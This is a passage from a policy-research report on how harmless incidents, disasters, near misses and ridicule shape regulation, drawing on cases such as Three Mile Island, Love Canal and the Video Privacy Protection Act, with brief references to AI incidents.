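| Laws loosening gun control | +115% | Decrease, not significant |
| Laws tightening gun control | No significant change | No significant change |

Under Republican control, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled. More recently, in the year after a gunman attacked Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a programme that trains school staff to carry weapons. A mass shooting draws attention to guns, but the party in power decides how to respond, and it may see wider gun ownership as the solution. Gun-rights supporters were also better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson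 Review that advocates of stricter laws had become better prepared to promote specific policies, so the same events might have different results today.

The doubling started from a low level because an average state passed only about one loosening law every four years. The people judging the laws also often disagreed, and the researchers could use only 37 percent of the enacted laws for this part of the analysis. Their estimate for stricter laws in Democratic states is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third.

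One finding suggests that very deadly attacks lead to stricter laws. After shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures controlled by either party passed more laws tightening gun control. That result is based on only eleven cases, each a single state in a single year. The study also compared states with one another, so it could not detect national responses.

Voters seem to have reacted differently from legislatures. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimates that mass shootings cost Republicans 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the counties where they happened. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones gave similar results. A failed attack is much like a near miss, so the comparison suggests that deaths had a political effect beyond that of the attempt. Successful attacks presumably also got more coverage, which may explain some of the difference.

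That comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an incident without victims. The disaster data, for example, include only events that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. They show that governments respond more to harmful events that get more coverage, but not how governments respond when an event gets a great deal of coverage and hurts nobody.

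When states passed stricter gun laws, some local governments resisted them. UCLA Anderson Review cites a count of more than 400 American cities and towns that had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

Air safety differs because a regulator can change the rules without a vote by legislators. Air crashes also get attention far out of proportion to the deaths they cause. In one week of July 1996, 842 people died on American roads without any national coverage, according to the book chapter *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*. The explosion of TWA flight 800 after it left New York that same week killed 230 people and became the year's top news story. Days later, 83 percent of regular fliers told pollsters that airlines and the government should spend more on safety, even if fares rose.

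In *The Plane Truth* (2003), Cobb and Primo examine the airline crashes of the 1990s. They find that officials often proposed regulations after a crash, but that meaningful change often did not follow. They criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, for reacting to publicised crashes instead of dealing with wider problems such as outdated air traffic control.

Wald (2004), a *New York Times* reporter who covered air safety, objects in the review *Crash Course* that this conclusion is partly circular. Cobb and Primo learned what the FAA did largely from newspaper articles, so they would have missed many of the rules that newspapers never mentioned. This would make the agency look more driven by the press than it was.

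Wald's objection weakens the general claim that publicity drives air safety rules, but it doesn't refute the individual cases. The three crashes that the book examines most closely drew the FAA's attention to hazardous cargo, sparks in a fuel system and a faulty hydraulic part, all specific faults that engineers could correct. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot impose rules, but it tells the FAA what caused a crash and recommends changes. After a publicised crash, the FAA therefore has both a proposal and the power to adopt it, whereas legislators responding to a mass shooting are divided over the solution.

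## Why an incident that hurt no one can still be evidence of danger

Studies of disasters and shootings measure an event by its victims and its news coverage. An event that hurt nobody may give officials a better reason to respond, by teaching them something about the future. In "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can disturb society more than a deadly one in a familiar system, because people take the small accident as a sign that worse may follow.

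### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic based his account on surveys in which people rated risks. In a 1978 study, he and his colleagues asked a group of people in Oregon to rate thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, and whether it could kill many people at once.

Many of these ratings were correlated, so two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity, could summarise them. A risk scores high on dread if people think it is uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. Researchers who repeated the study almost forty years later with a more varied group of Americans found nearly the same ranking of risks, though dread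 had become more influential.

Slovic found that accidents have more signal value when the technology scores high on these factors. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a train wreck, which can kill many people without causing much concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand how railways fail. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may alarm the whole country if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the danger. Events other than accidents can also have high signal value. For example, if a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something.

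The ratings describe how people react, and unfamiliar things can alarm people for no good reason. Whether a harmless incident *should* alarm anyone depends on how much more likely the incident would be if the technology were dangerous than if it were safe.

### How much a harmless incident should change an estimate

Suppose a new technology is either well controlled, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, or badly controlled, with a 1 in 100 chance. An official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is badly controlled. The overall chance of disaster each year is therefore 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,680.

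A 5 percent chance of bad control means odds of 1 to 19. Then an incident happens that hurts no one but is 20 times as likely under bad control as under good control. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by 20. The new odds are 20 to 19, so the chance of bad control is now 20/39, or about 51 percent.

| What the official knows | Chance of bad control | Chance of disaster in a year |
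|---|---|---|
| No incident so far | 5% | 1 in 1,680 |
| A harmless incident, 20 times likelier under bad control | 51% | 1 in 193 |
| A fatal accident, equally likely under good and bad control | 5% | 1 in 1,680 |

The harmless incident raises the official's estimate of the chance of a disaster almost ninefold. The fatal accident changes neither figure, though it may be a strong reason to compensate the victims or prevent a repeat. Most real accidents fall between these two cases, because a badly run system usually has more accidents of every kind.

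The result depends heavily on the figure of twenty, which nobody can look up. If the incident were only twice as likely under bad control, the chance of bad control would rise from 5 percent to just under 10 percent. A careful company may also look harder for incidents and disclose more of them, which makes a disclosed incident weaker evidence of carelessness. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion is hard to interpret for the same reason.

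People who agree about the incident can still disagree about the danger if they started with different estimates of it. An engineer who first put the chance of bad control at 0.1 percent would raise it to only about 2 percent, while a critic who started at 50 percent would raise it to 95 percent. A company can therefore sincerely dismiss an incident that its critics consider close to proof.

### How alarm spreads beyond the event

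Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why events that experts consider minor can have severe social and economic effects. They call the process the social amplification of risk. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on information about an event. Each leaves out some details, emphasises others and adds an interpretation. People then respond, for example by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding regulation, and these responses have effects of their own.

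Four features of the information affect how likely amplification is: its volume, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it brings to mind. Heavy coverage can increase fear even if much of it is reassuring. Public arguments among experts make people doubt that anybody understands the hazard.

The effects of an incident can reach companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were at first pleased. Worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25 percent. Companies that sell similar products therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety.

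Society can also play down a serious risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite the public's low interest in the risks of smoking, driving without seat belts, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Public concern can also affect what regulators study. In 1984 the public was worried about residues of the pesticide EDB in food and groundwater, and the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure to EDB.

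One criticism is that the word "amplification" is ambiguous. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether it means that coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a true risk that society distorts, but they need the experts' estimate as a baseline to call a reaction amplified. They also describe their work as a framework and leave open whether it will predict which events cause an uproar. For now, it is more useful for tracing how a reaction spread than for predicting one.

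### The accident at Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-accident at a nuclear plant in California, opened in more than six hundred American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down.

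The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, describes the sequence of events in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The core, which contains the nuclear fuel, overheated.

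The worst confusion came two days later, on Friday 30 March. NRC staff, acting on erroneous information about a radiation release, advised the state to evacuate people downwind of the plant. About an hour later the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, effectively overruled them. Hendrie then told Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, "We really don't know what is going on."

Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed 23 schools. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, about 3,500 people left on that advice, 83 percent of those it covered. But some 144,000 people within fifteen miles left at some point during the crisis. There were also reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode.

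The physical harm was slight. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. A University of Pittsburgh team followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. In 2000 they reported no consistent evidence that the radiation had affected death rates, and data up to 1998 later gave much the same result.

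In 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that the accident had increased lung cancer and leukaemia. The earlier study's researchers, one of them a prominent critic of nuclear power, rejected this conclusion. Most of the evidence supports them, though it can't rule out a very small effect. The evacuation and the fear also harmed people who lived nearby.

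The accident was evidence that severe accidents were more likely than the industry had believed. Walker writes that both the industry and the NRC had regarded a major release of radiation as virtually inconceivable. But the accident was also evidence that the building around a reactor could contain most of the danger. About half the core melted, yet the building held in almost all of the most dangerous material. Of an estimated 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 in the core, fewer than 20 escaped.

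During the Three Mile Island crisis, nobody knew that the core had melted, so the evidence that a meltdown could release little iodine came too late to affect the first reaction. The historian J. Samuel Walker believes that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known about the melting. It was also hard to generalise from one accident, and experiments in the mid-1980s suggested that another severe accident might release more iodine.

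The film may have made the accident more frightening. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* suggests that people who want to influence the response to a future AI incident should try to shape the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction. But nobody can observe how Americans would have reacted without the film. Nuclear power was already controversial, and by one estimate press coverage of it had grown 400 percent between 1972 and 1976. According to Walker, the accident also magnified the film's impact.

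### What the accident changed

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided appointing people with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission took more than 150 depositions and reported in October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident to a minor incident if not for human failures.

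The commission blamed the companies and the NRC for poor training, confusing control rooms and a failure to share information about earlier problems. It made 44 recommendations. Carter's staff and the agencies involved fully endorsed 38 of them, but the White House rejected a proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. A proposal within the commission for a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed.

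The NRC had begun changing its rules before the commission reported. It added a dedicated telephone line from every plant to its headquarters, required better instruments and radiation monitoring, tightened the licensing of senior operators, and expanded a programme that stationed inspectors at plants.

The most contentious new rule concerned evacuation. From August 1980, the NRC would not license a new plant to operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. Planners had to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. The NRC adopted the rule even though it could not force state and local governments to cooperate, which gave them a way to block a reactor by refusing to plan.

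These reforms qualify Birkland's judgement that the political results of Three Mile Island were less concrete than those of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He was right about legislation, but the NRC could adopt binding rules without a new law from Congress. As in air safety, investigators had identified specific faults to correct.

The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million. Utility executives had realised that a serious accident at one plant could destroy the whole industry, and they wanted to limit the NRC's involvement in how they managed their plants. The institute inspected and rated plants and put pressure on the executives of poor performers, a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

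In 1987 investigators discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut down the plant for two years, and the institute pressured the company's board into replacing its top executives. The episode shows that bad practices had survived eight years of reform, but also that executives could now lose their jobs over them.

Measures of safety improved across the industry after the mid-1980s, with fewer automatic shutdowns and less exposure of workers to radiation. Plants also went from producing power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s to 70 percent a decade later. Greater experience may explain some of this improvement, but the reforms plausibly contributed, and the reforms lasted long after the crisis ended.

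### Why reactor orders had already fallen

Orders for American nuclear plants collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending their construction. Walker counts 44 orders in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. By late 1975, utilities had delayed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled another nine.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that about 40 percent of all cancelled American reactors were abandoned before 1979. They emphasise several other causes:

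- Electricity demand had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3 percent.
- Utilities usually wanted 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed at peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more.
- Interest rates peaked at about 20 percent around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of projects that took many years to build.
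- Companies had rushed to build larger reactors before they had enough experience with smaller ones, and began some with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.
- A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, so investors began to bear risks that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other factors together affected new orders more than Three Mile Island did. They accept that the accident increased costs and delays for some reactors already under construction, though they can't calculate by how much.

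It is easier to connect Three Mile Island to the new safety rules than to the fall in reactor orders, because investigators traced particular failures and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its requirements in response. Blaming the accident for the industry's whole decline would greatly overestimate what one incident can do.

### Why people often find a near miss reassuring

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, almost the same accident began at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open there too, but an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of both reactors, gave other plants an effective warning. The Kemeny Commission concluded that such a warning could have prevented the 1979 accident.

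An engineer, Carlyle Michelson, had also written a report in 1977 on how operators could misjudge the amount of cooling water in a reactor. The NRC and the manufacturer received drafts. Both groups of experts therefore had strong evidence of danger, but they did not act on it until a worse event drew national attention.

Experiments suggest that this is a common reaction. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded.

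Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change decisions. They gave participants data on the chance of failure, but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses were more willing to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think the chance of failure had fallen.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar effect with hurricanes and floods. Expertise may not prevent it, since Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and the public took less protective action after a near miss.

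Feeling safer after a harmless incident is sometimes reasonable. If a safeguard stopped the incident, and a safeguard is twice as likely to do so in a well-controlled system as in a badly controlled one, the official in the earlier example should lower the estimated chance of bad control from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. The estimated chance of disaster would then fall by about 40 percent. It is a mistake to draw the same conclusion when luck prevented the harm. At Davis-Besse, an operator's good response was evidence about that operator but no evidence that operators elsewhere would do the same.

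A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In a 2012 paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged people to take precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

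Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Dillon-Merrill (2020) adds that people draw different conclusions from the same facts about costs and probabilities depending on their own experience of near misses, so statistics alone may not persuade them to act. When a company announces "our safeguards worked" and a critic replies "we were lucky", the description people accept may therefore determine how they respond.

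A harmless scare does not always make people complacent. Dillon describes a 1998 study of South Carolina residents whom Hurricane Bertha had missed in 1996. The researchers found no sign that residents ignored the danger from Hurricane Fran later in 1996 because the warning about Bertha had been a false alarm.

These experiments are strong evidence that a harmless incident does not automatically alarm people. They are weaker evidence about regulation, because most participants made hypothetical choices about their own safety or a project. An official who regulates other people's technology does not lose the benefits of using it and may face blame if a disaster follows. Still, the NRC's response to Davis-Besse shows that regulators can make the same mistake.

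While the Three Mile Island accident was happening, it was hard to present it as a success for the safeguards. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, later said that the sight of experts who didn't know what to do shook the public most. Their confusion made the accident look like a near-disaster, even though the containment building had worked.

### How repetition can turn a weak signal into a strong belief

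Alarm can also grow without any new evidence. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how in a 1999 article, "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation". People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. If a few people express alarm, others hear about the danger more often, find it more plausible and pass the alarm on.

Kuran and Sunstein identify two reasons why people join a cascade of concern. Some lack information and assume that so many others must have good grounds for worry. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous. Campaigners, companies and politicians can start or encourage a cascade deliberately. Cascades can also spread reassurance, when people repeatedly hear that something is safe.

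In the numerical example, one incident raised the official's estimate of the chance of bad control from 5 to 51 percent. If the official then reads a second account of the same incident and mistakes it for a separate one, the odds rise by another factor of twenty, to 400 to 19. The estimate becomes 95 percent, although nothing else has happened. A viral incident is particularly likely to cause this error because people see so many versions of it.

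Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a former chemical dump. Residents complained of chemicals in their basements and yards, and of miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. In 1978 the state declared an emergency and began moving the families closest to the dump. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of the 36 residents tested. The study had no proper comparison group, but within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites.

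Kuran and Sunstein argue that media coverage and campaigning created a national belief in a health disaster that scientists had not established. Kasperson and colleagues summarise a related argument by the sociologist Allan Mazur, that coverage of Love Canal and Three Mile Island reported the issues and, by its sheer quantity, also helped define them.

Other people regard Love Canal as a justified alarm. Chemicals had spread beyond the dump, and a study of a small neighbourhood can easily miss an increase in a rare disease. Later research by New York's health department found no overall excess of cancer among former residents, but more premature births than expected at Love Canal during the years of exposure. Those results do not prove that the chemicals caused the early births, and the evidence of harm was probably weaker than the public believed in 1980, but it is hard to dismiss the residents'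 fears as the product of publicity.

The Superfund law also applied to dumps across the country, so its value does not depend entirely on how many people became ill at Love Canal. Officials could reasonably have concluded that other towns had buried chemicals under similarly poor controls. Kuran and Sunstein were sceptical that the law directed money to the most dangerous sites, but that is a separate question.

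They wanted experts to have more influence over risk policy and the public to have better information for comparing risks. That would help when repetition has made weak evidence of danger seem stronger. It would not have been enough after Davis-Besse, where the experts already had the information and the public had never heard of the incident.

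## How amusement changes the demand for rules

People share stories about some incidents because they are frightening and others because they are funny. Amusement helps news of an incident reach more people, but it may also make each of them less concerned, so it could make regulation either more or less likely. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from advertisements and customer complaints, so applying it to technology incidents requires some inference.

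### Which emotions make people share

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, collected the 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. About 20 percent made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for how much anger, anxiety, awe and sadness each evoked.

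Anger had the largest effect of the four. An article one standard deviation above average for anger was 34 percent more likely to make the list, which would raise a typical article's chance from 20 to about 27 percent. The same increase in awe raised the chance by 30 percent and the same increase in anxiety raised it by 21 percent, while the same increase in sadness lowered it by 16 percent. These estimates control for how prominently editors displayed an article and how useful, interesting or surprising it was.

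Berger and Milkman attribute the pattern to arousal. Anger, anxiety and awe put people in an active state, while sadness makes them passive. If that is right, a story about a death that mainly makes readers sad may spread less than a story about a harmless incident that makes them angry.

The raters did not score amusement, so the evidence on it comes from an experiment in which 49 people read about an advertising campaign for Jimmy Dean, a brand of pork sausages. In the less amusing version the company hired a farmer as its spokesman, and in the more amusing version it hired a rabbi. On a seven-point scale, readers rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 2.92 for the farmer and 3.97 for the rabbi. In a similar experiment with 45 people, making a story about an airline that damaged musicians' guitars more infuriating raised the score from 3.37 to 5.71. The stories were too different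 for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to think that amusement spreads news better than anger does.

Other research also finds that humour helps a message spread. A campaign study summarised on Social Science Space found that humour can extend a campaign's reach through sharing. *That's some positive energy*, by Cacciatore, Yeo and colleagues, found that people who were more amused by a scientist's jokes on Twitter were more likely to comment.

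McGraw, Warren and Kan (2015), in *Humorous Complaining*, had 75 students in Milan post a complaint on Facebook and randomly assigned each student to make it funny or serious. The funny complaints received an average of 9.07 likes and the serious ones 5.59, but both received about the same number of comments. Students in Colorado who later read the posts said they would be only slightly more likely to share the funny ones (2.63 against 2.42 on a seven-point scale).

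None of these studies repeats the newspaper analysis, which covers one newspaper's readers during a presidential election and a financial crisis. The studies make it plausible that a funny AI failure will spread further than a dull one, but they don't show by how much.

### Why a joke can make a problem seem smaller

In 2010 McGraw and Warren proposed that people laugh at a "benign violation", something that seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. The violation can be a physical threat, an insult, or a breach of logic or manners. Tickling, for example, is an attack that does no harm. *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) gives the example of a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers, which would stop being funny if the cats hurt anyone.

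Similarly, the gun alert over a bag of Doritos is much less funny to a reader who knows that students say police handcuffed them.

The effect of laughter on concern is hard to measure. If people laugh only at what already seems harmless, they will worry little about amusing incidents even if the laughter itself changes nothing. To isolate its effect, researchers have to keep the problem the same and change only the joke.

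McGraw, Warren and Kan came close to doing this with 1,214 Facebook users. They added either a laughing face and "#lol" or an angry face and "#ugh" to 37 complaints. Each participant saw one complaint and imagined that a close friend had posted it.

| Response | Laughing version | Angry version |
|---|---|---|
| Would "like" the post | 43% | 37% |
| Would comment | 23% | 32% |
| Would express sympathy or concern in a comment | 4% | 9% |
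| Would send a private message to check on the friend | 12% | 16% |

People who saw the post with a laughing face found it only slightly funnier, but much less serious, than people who saw it with an angry face. The study had no neutral version, so the angry face may have increased concern as much as the laughing face reduced it.

Another of their experiments tested whether humour affects the chance of getting a remedy. The researchers asked 105 people to imagine managing two restaurants, each with a complaint against it on Facebook. One complaint was funny, for example comparing a steak to a hockey puck, and the other was serious, but both were about equally negative. Only 40 percent gave priority to the funny complaint. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the importance of responding at 3.75 for the funny complaint and 4.17 for the serious one. The difference in ratings is small,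 and the choice was hypothetical, with no real money at stake.

The last study used 46 one-star Amazon reviews of sugar-free gummy bears, which had given the reviewers digestive trouble. Readers were less willing to offer compensation when they found a review funnier (a correlation of −0.60). Funniness no longer had a measurable effect on compensation after the researchers accounted for how unserious the situation seemed. They conclude that people withhold help because the problem seems harmless, not because they are amused. But funniness and apparent harmlessness were so closely correlated (0.93) that 46 reviews are too few to separate their effects with confidence.

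### Public campaigns that use jokes

Campaigns about social problems are closer to regulation than complaints about restaurants are. *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) reports two studies of public service announcements. In the first, people who watched a funny announcement judged the social issue less important to solve than people who watched a matched serious one.

The second study measured behaviour. Working with a non-profit that wanted to teach young adults about sexual health, the researchers found that funny announcements led fewer viewers to look for health information than a serious one did. The films were probably those that McGraw and a co-author described in *Wired*. In the original, a spokesman loses his temper while reading out statistics on birth control. The new versions included a serious one and two with gentler teasing, so the comparison did not depend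 on a single joke.

Schiro then ran four more studies, some using advertisements against texting while driving. Attempts at humour made the message seem less serious even when nobody found them funny. However, people liked funnier advertisements better, and found an advertisement more persuasive when they liked it. A very funny advertisement could therefore make up for seeming less serious, while a weak joke made the issue seem trivial without making the advertisement better liked. Schiro concludes that humour may be worth using to reach more people, but not because it persuades better.

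That distinction helps explain some results that seem to conflict. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes research on messages such as a flu vaccine advertisement with the headline "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy". People who found the messages funnier had more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions to act. But how funny they found a message depended on their existing attitudes and values, so agreement may have caused the amusement. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* found that seeing a message as funny reduced people's resistance to persuasion, while the use of humour increased it in other ways.

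The effect may also change with time. A 2007 study by Nabi and colleagues found that people followed funny messages about social issues closely and argued with them less, but discounted them as "just a joke". The researchers suggested that the influence of such a message might grow later, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect. People may remember the content after forgetting why they dismissed it. Surveys taken the day after a viral AI failure could therefore underestimate its eventual influence.

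### The argument from amusement to inaction

These findings suggest an argument about politics, which has four steps:

1. People share amusing incidents more than other incidents.
2. People who are amused by an incident judge the problem less severe.
3. People who judge a problem less severe demand less of a remedy.
4. Less demand for a remedy leads to fewer binding rules.

Researchers have tested the first three steps in studies about sausages, restaurants and public health films. The remedies in those tests were refunds, sympathy and a search for information. Someone who would not refund a joking customer might still want the government to inspect restaurants. Warren and Reimann cite some of the same research in *Crazy Funny Cool Theory* and write that humour is "unlikely to inspire action or change". That is a reasonable summary of how individuals respond, but the evidence does not cover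 governments.

The fourth step is a fairly weak inference. Jones and colleagues found only a slight link between public concern and federal statutes, and some regulators can act without waiting for public demand. An incident that amuses the public may still worry the few officials who can act on it.

Amusement could either raise or lower total demand for a rule, meaning the number of people who want one. It increases the number of people who hear about an incident but reduces the share of them who want a rule. Suppose a serious report reaches 1 million people and 10 percent of them want a rule, for a total of 100,000. If a funny version reaches 3 million and only 4 percent want one, the total is 120,000.

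In the Facebook experiment, 9 percent of people would have expressed concern about the angry version and 4 percent about the laughing one. As a rough estimate, the laughing version would need 2.25 times as many readers to attract as many expressions of concern. A popular joke can easily exceed that, although legislators may care less about a large, mildly concerned audience than about their own party's supporters.

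### When ridicule leads to action

Ridicule can also embarrass an institution into acting. In 2009 the musician Dave Carroll posted a comic song called "United Breaks Guitars" after United Airlines refused to pay for his damaged guitar. Millions of people watched it, and it became a public relations disaster for the airline. McGraw, Warren and Kan accept that such attention may lead a company to address a complaint it had ignored. The imaginary restaurant managers in their experiment had no sign that the joke about the steak had spread, so the experiment could not detect this effect.

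Jokes can also draw press attention to a failure. A Comcast customer filmed a repairman who had fallen asleep on the customer's sofa while on hold with Comcast. More than 1.5 million people watched the video, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported the story.

Amusement does not always protect the target. *When Does Humorous Marketing Hurt Brands?* (Warren and McGraw, 2016) found that a funny advertisement can damage a brand by causing negative feelings, particularly if the joke is threatening or mocks a group of people. In an earlier experiment that McGraw describes in *Wired*, participants laughed at an advertisement in which a cartoon lime urinates into a glass of cola, but they were also disgusted and afterwards preferred tea, juice or water to the cola.

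These cases show that ridicule can hurt a company, but they are weaker evidence that ridicule leads to regulation. People remember "United Breaks Guitars" because it worked, and nobody has counted the comic complaints that companies ignored. An embarrassed company can also fix the fault people are laughing at, which removes a reason for a rule. Invented court citations and Gemini's inaccurate historical images drew ridicule and a response from institutions, but they also made people angry, so they are poor tests of the effect of amusement alone.

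A joke might also prepare the public for a more serious event later. In the Milan experiment, readers remembered the funny complaints better than the serious ones. The Center for Media & Social Impact's *The Laughter Effect* (2016) argues that sharing funny messages starts conversations and multiplies the reach of a serious subject. Someone who has laughed at a chatbot's mistakes knows that chatbots make them, and may find a report of a harmful mistake easier to believe.

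But people may remember the technology as ridiculous rather than dangerous. If jokes make AI feel familiar without helping anyone understand it, they could also make people less likely to see the next incident as a warning, much as near misses can reassure people without good reason.

### What evidence would settle the question

A direct test would randomly assign people to read a funny, neutral or angry account of the same real AI incident, with the same facts about damage. Without the neutral account, researchers couldn't tell whether humour lowers concern or anger raises it. They would record whether people actually shared the story, how serious they thought the problem was, and whether they supported a specific binding rule. Multiplying reach by support would show whether humour increased or reduced total demand for the rule.

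To test for a delayed effect, the researchers would question the same people some weeks later and then tell half of them about a harmful incident involving the same technology. If jokes prepare the public, people who first read the funny account should respond more strongly to the harmful incident than people who read the neutral account. If jokes make the technology seem harmless, people who read the funny account should respond less strongly.

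Even that experiment would leave the fourth step untested, because ordinary readers do not adopt rules. Legislative staff and regulators would have to take part too. Researchers would also need to follow real incidents that did similar damage but drew different amounts of ridicule, and record which led to binding rules and which led only to a fix by the company.

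## Harmless incidents and disasters in the history of earlier technologies

Real incidents involving older technologies allow a rough version of that comparison, because enough time has passed to see which rules governments adopted and whether they lasted. The cases here are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often incidents lead to rules. But most are documented well enough to trace what the incident changed.

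### Robert Bork's video rentals

In September 1987, during Senate hearings on Judge Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a weekly Washington newspaper published a profile based on the titles of 146 films his family had rented. A local video shop had given the records to a reporter, according to *Video Privacy Protection Act*, a page by the privacy campaign group EPIC. The article invaded the family's privacy but did little other damage. Bork joked about the world learning that he watched dull films, and the Senate rejected him mainly because of his legal views.

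Senators could easily imagine their own video rental records being published. Alan Simpson told the hearing that the article about Bork's rentals seemed "more real than anything I know about the right to privacy". Patrick Leahy included himself in a list of people whose viewing was nobody else's business. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988) also describes a less publicised incident in which a lawyer in a custody case asked for a father's rental records to show he was an unfit parent. The father had more to lose than Bork did, but the committee calls the Bork article the impetus for the law.

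Congress had plenty of earlier work to draw on. Since 1970 it had passed privacy laws on credit reports, school files and bank records, and a 1984 law protected records of what people watched on cable television, but none of these laws covered video shops. In 1977 a federal commission had recommended a general duty of confidentiality for organisations that keep personal records.

A member of the House introduced the first bill 26 days after the article appeared, and the Video Privacy Protection Act became law a little over thirteen months after the article, on 5 November 1988. The House passed it by voice vote, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill*. The act bars video shops from revealing what a customer has rented or bought unless the customer consents in writing, with exceptions such as court orders, and lets customers sue for damages.

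The sponsors had also wanted to protect library records. The FBI asked for a way to obtain them without a court order, and the House subcommittee refused, according to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*. The Senate Judiciary Committee could not agree on how the library section would apply to law enforcement, so it dropped that section and passed the rest of the bill.

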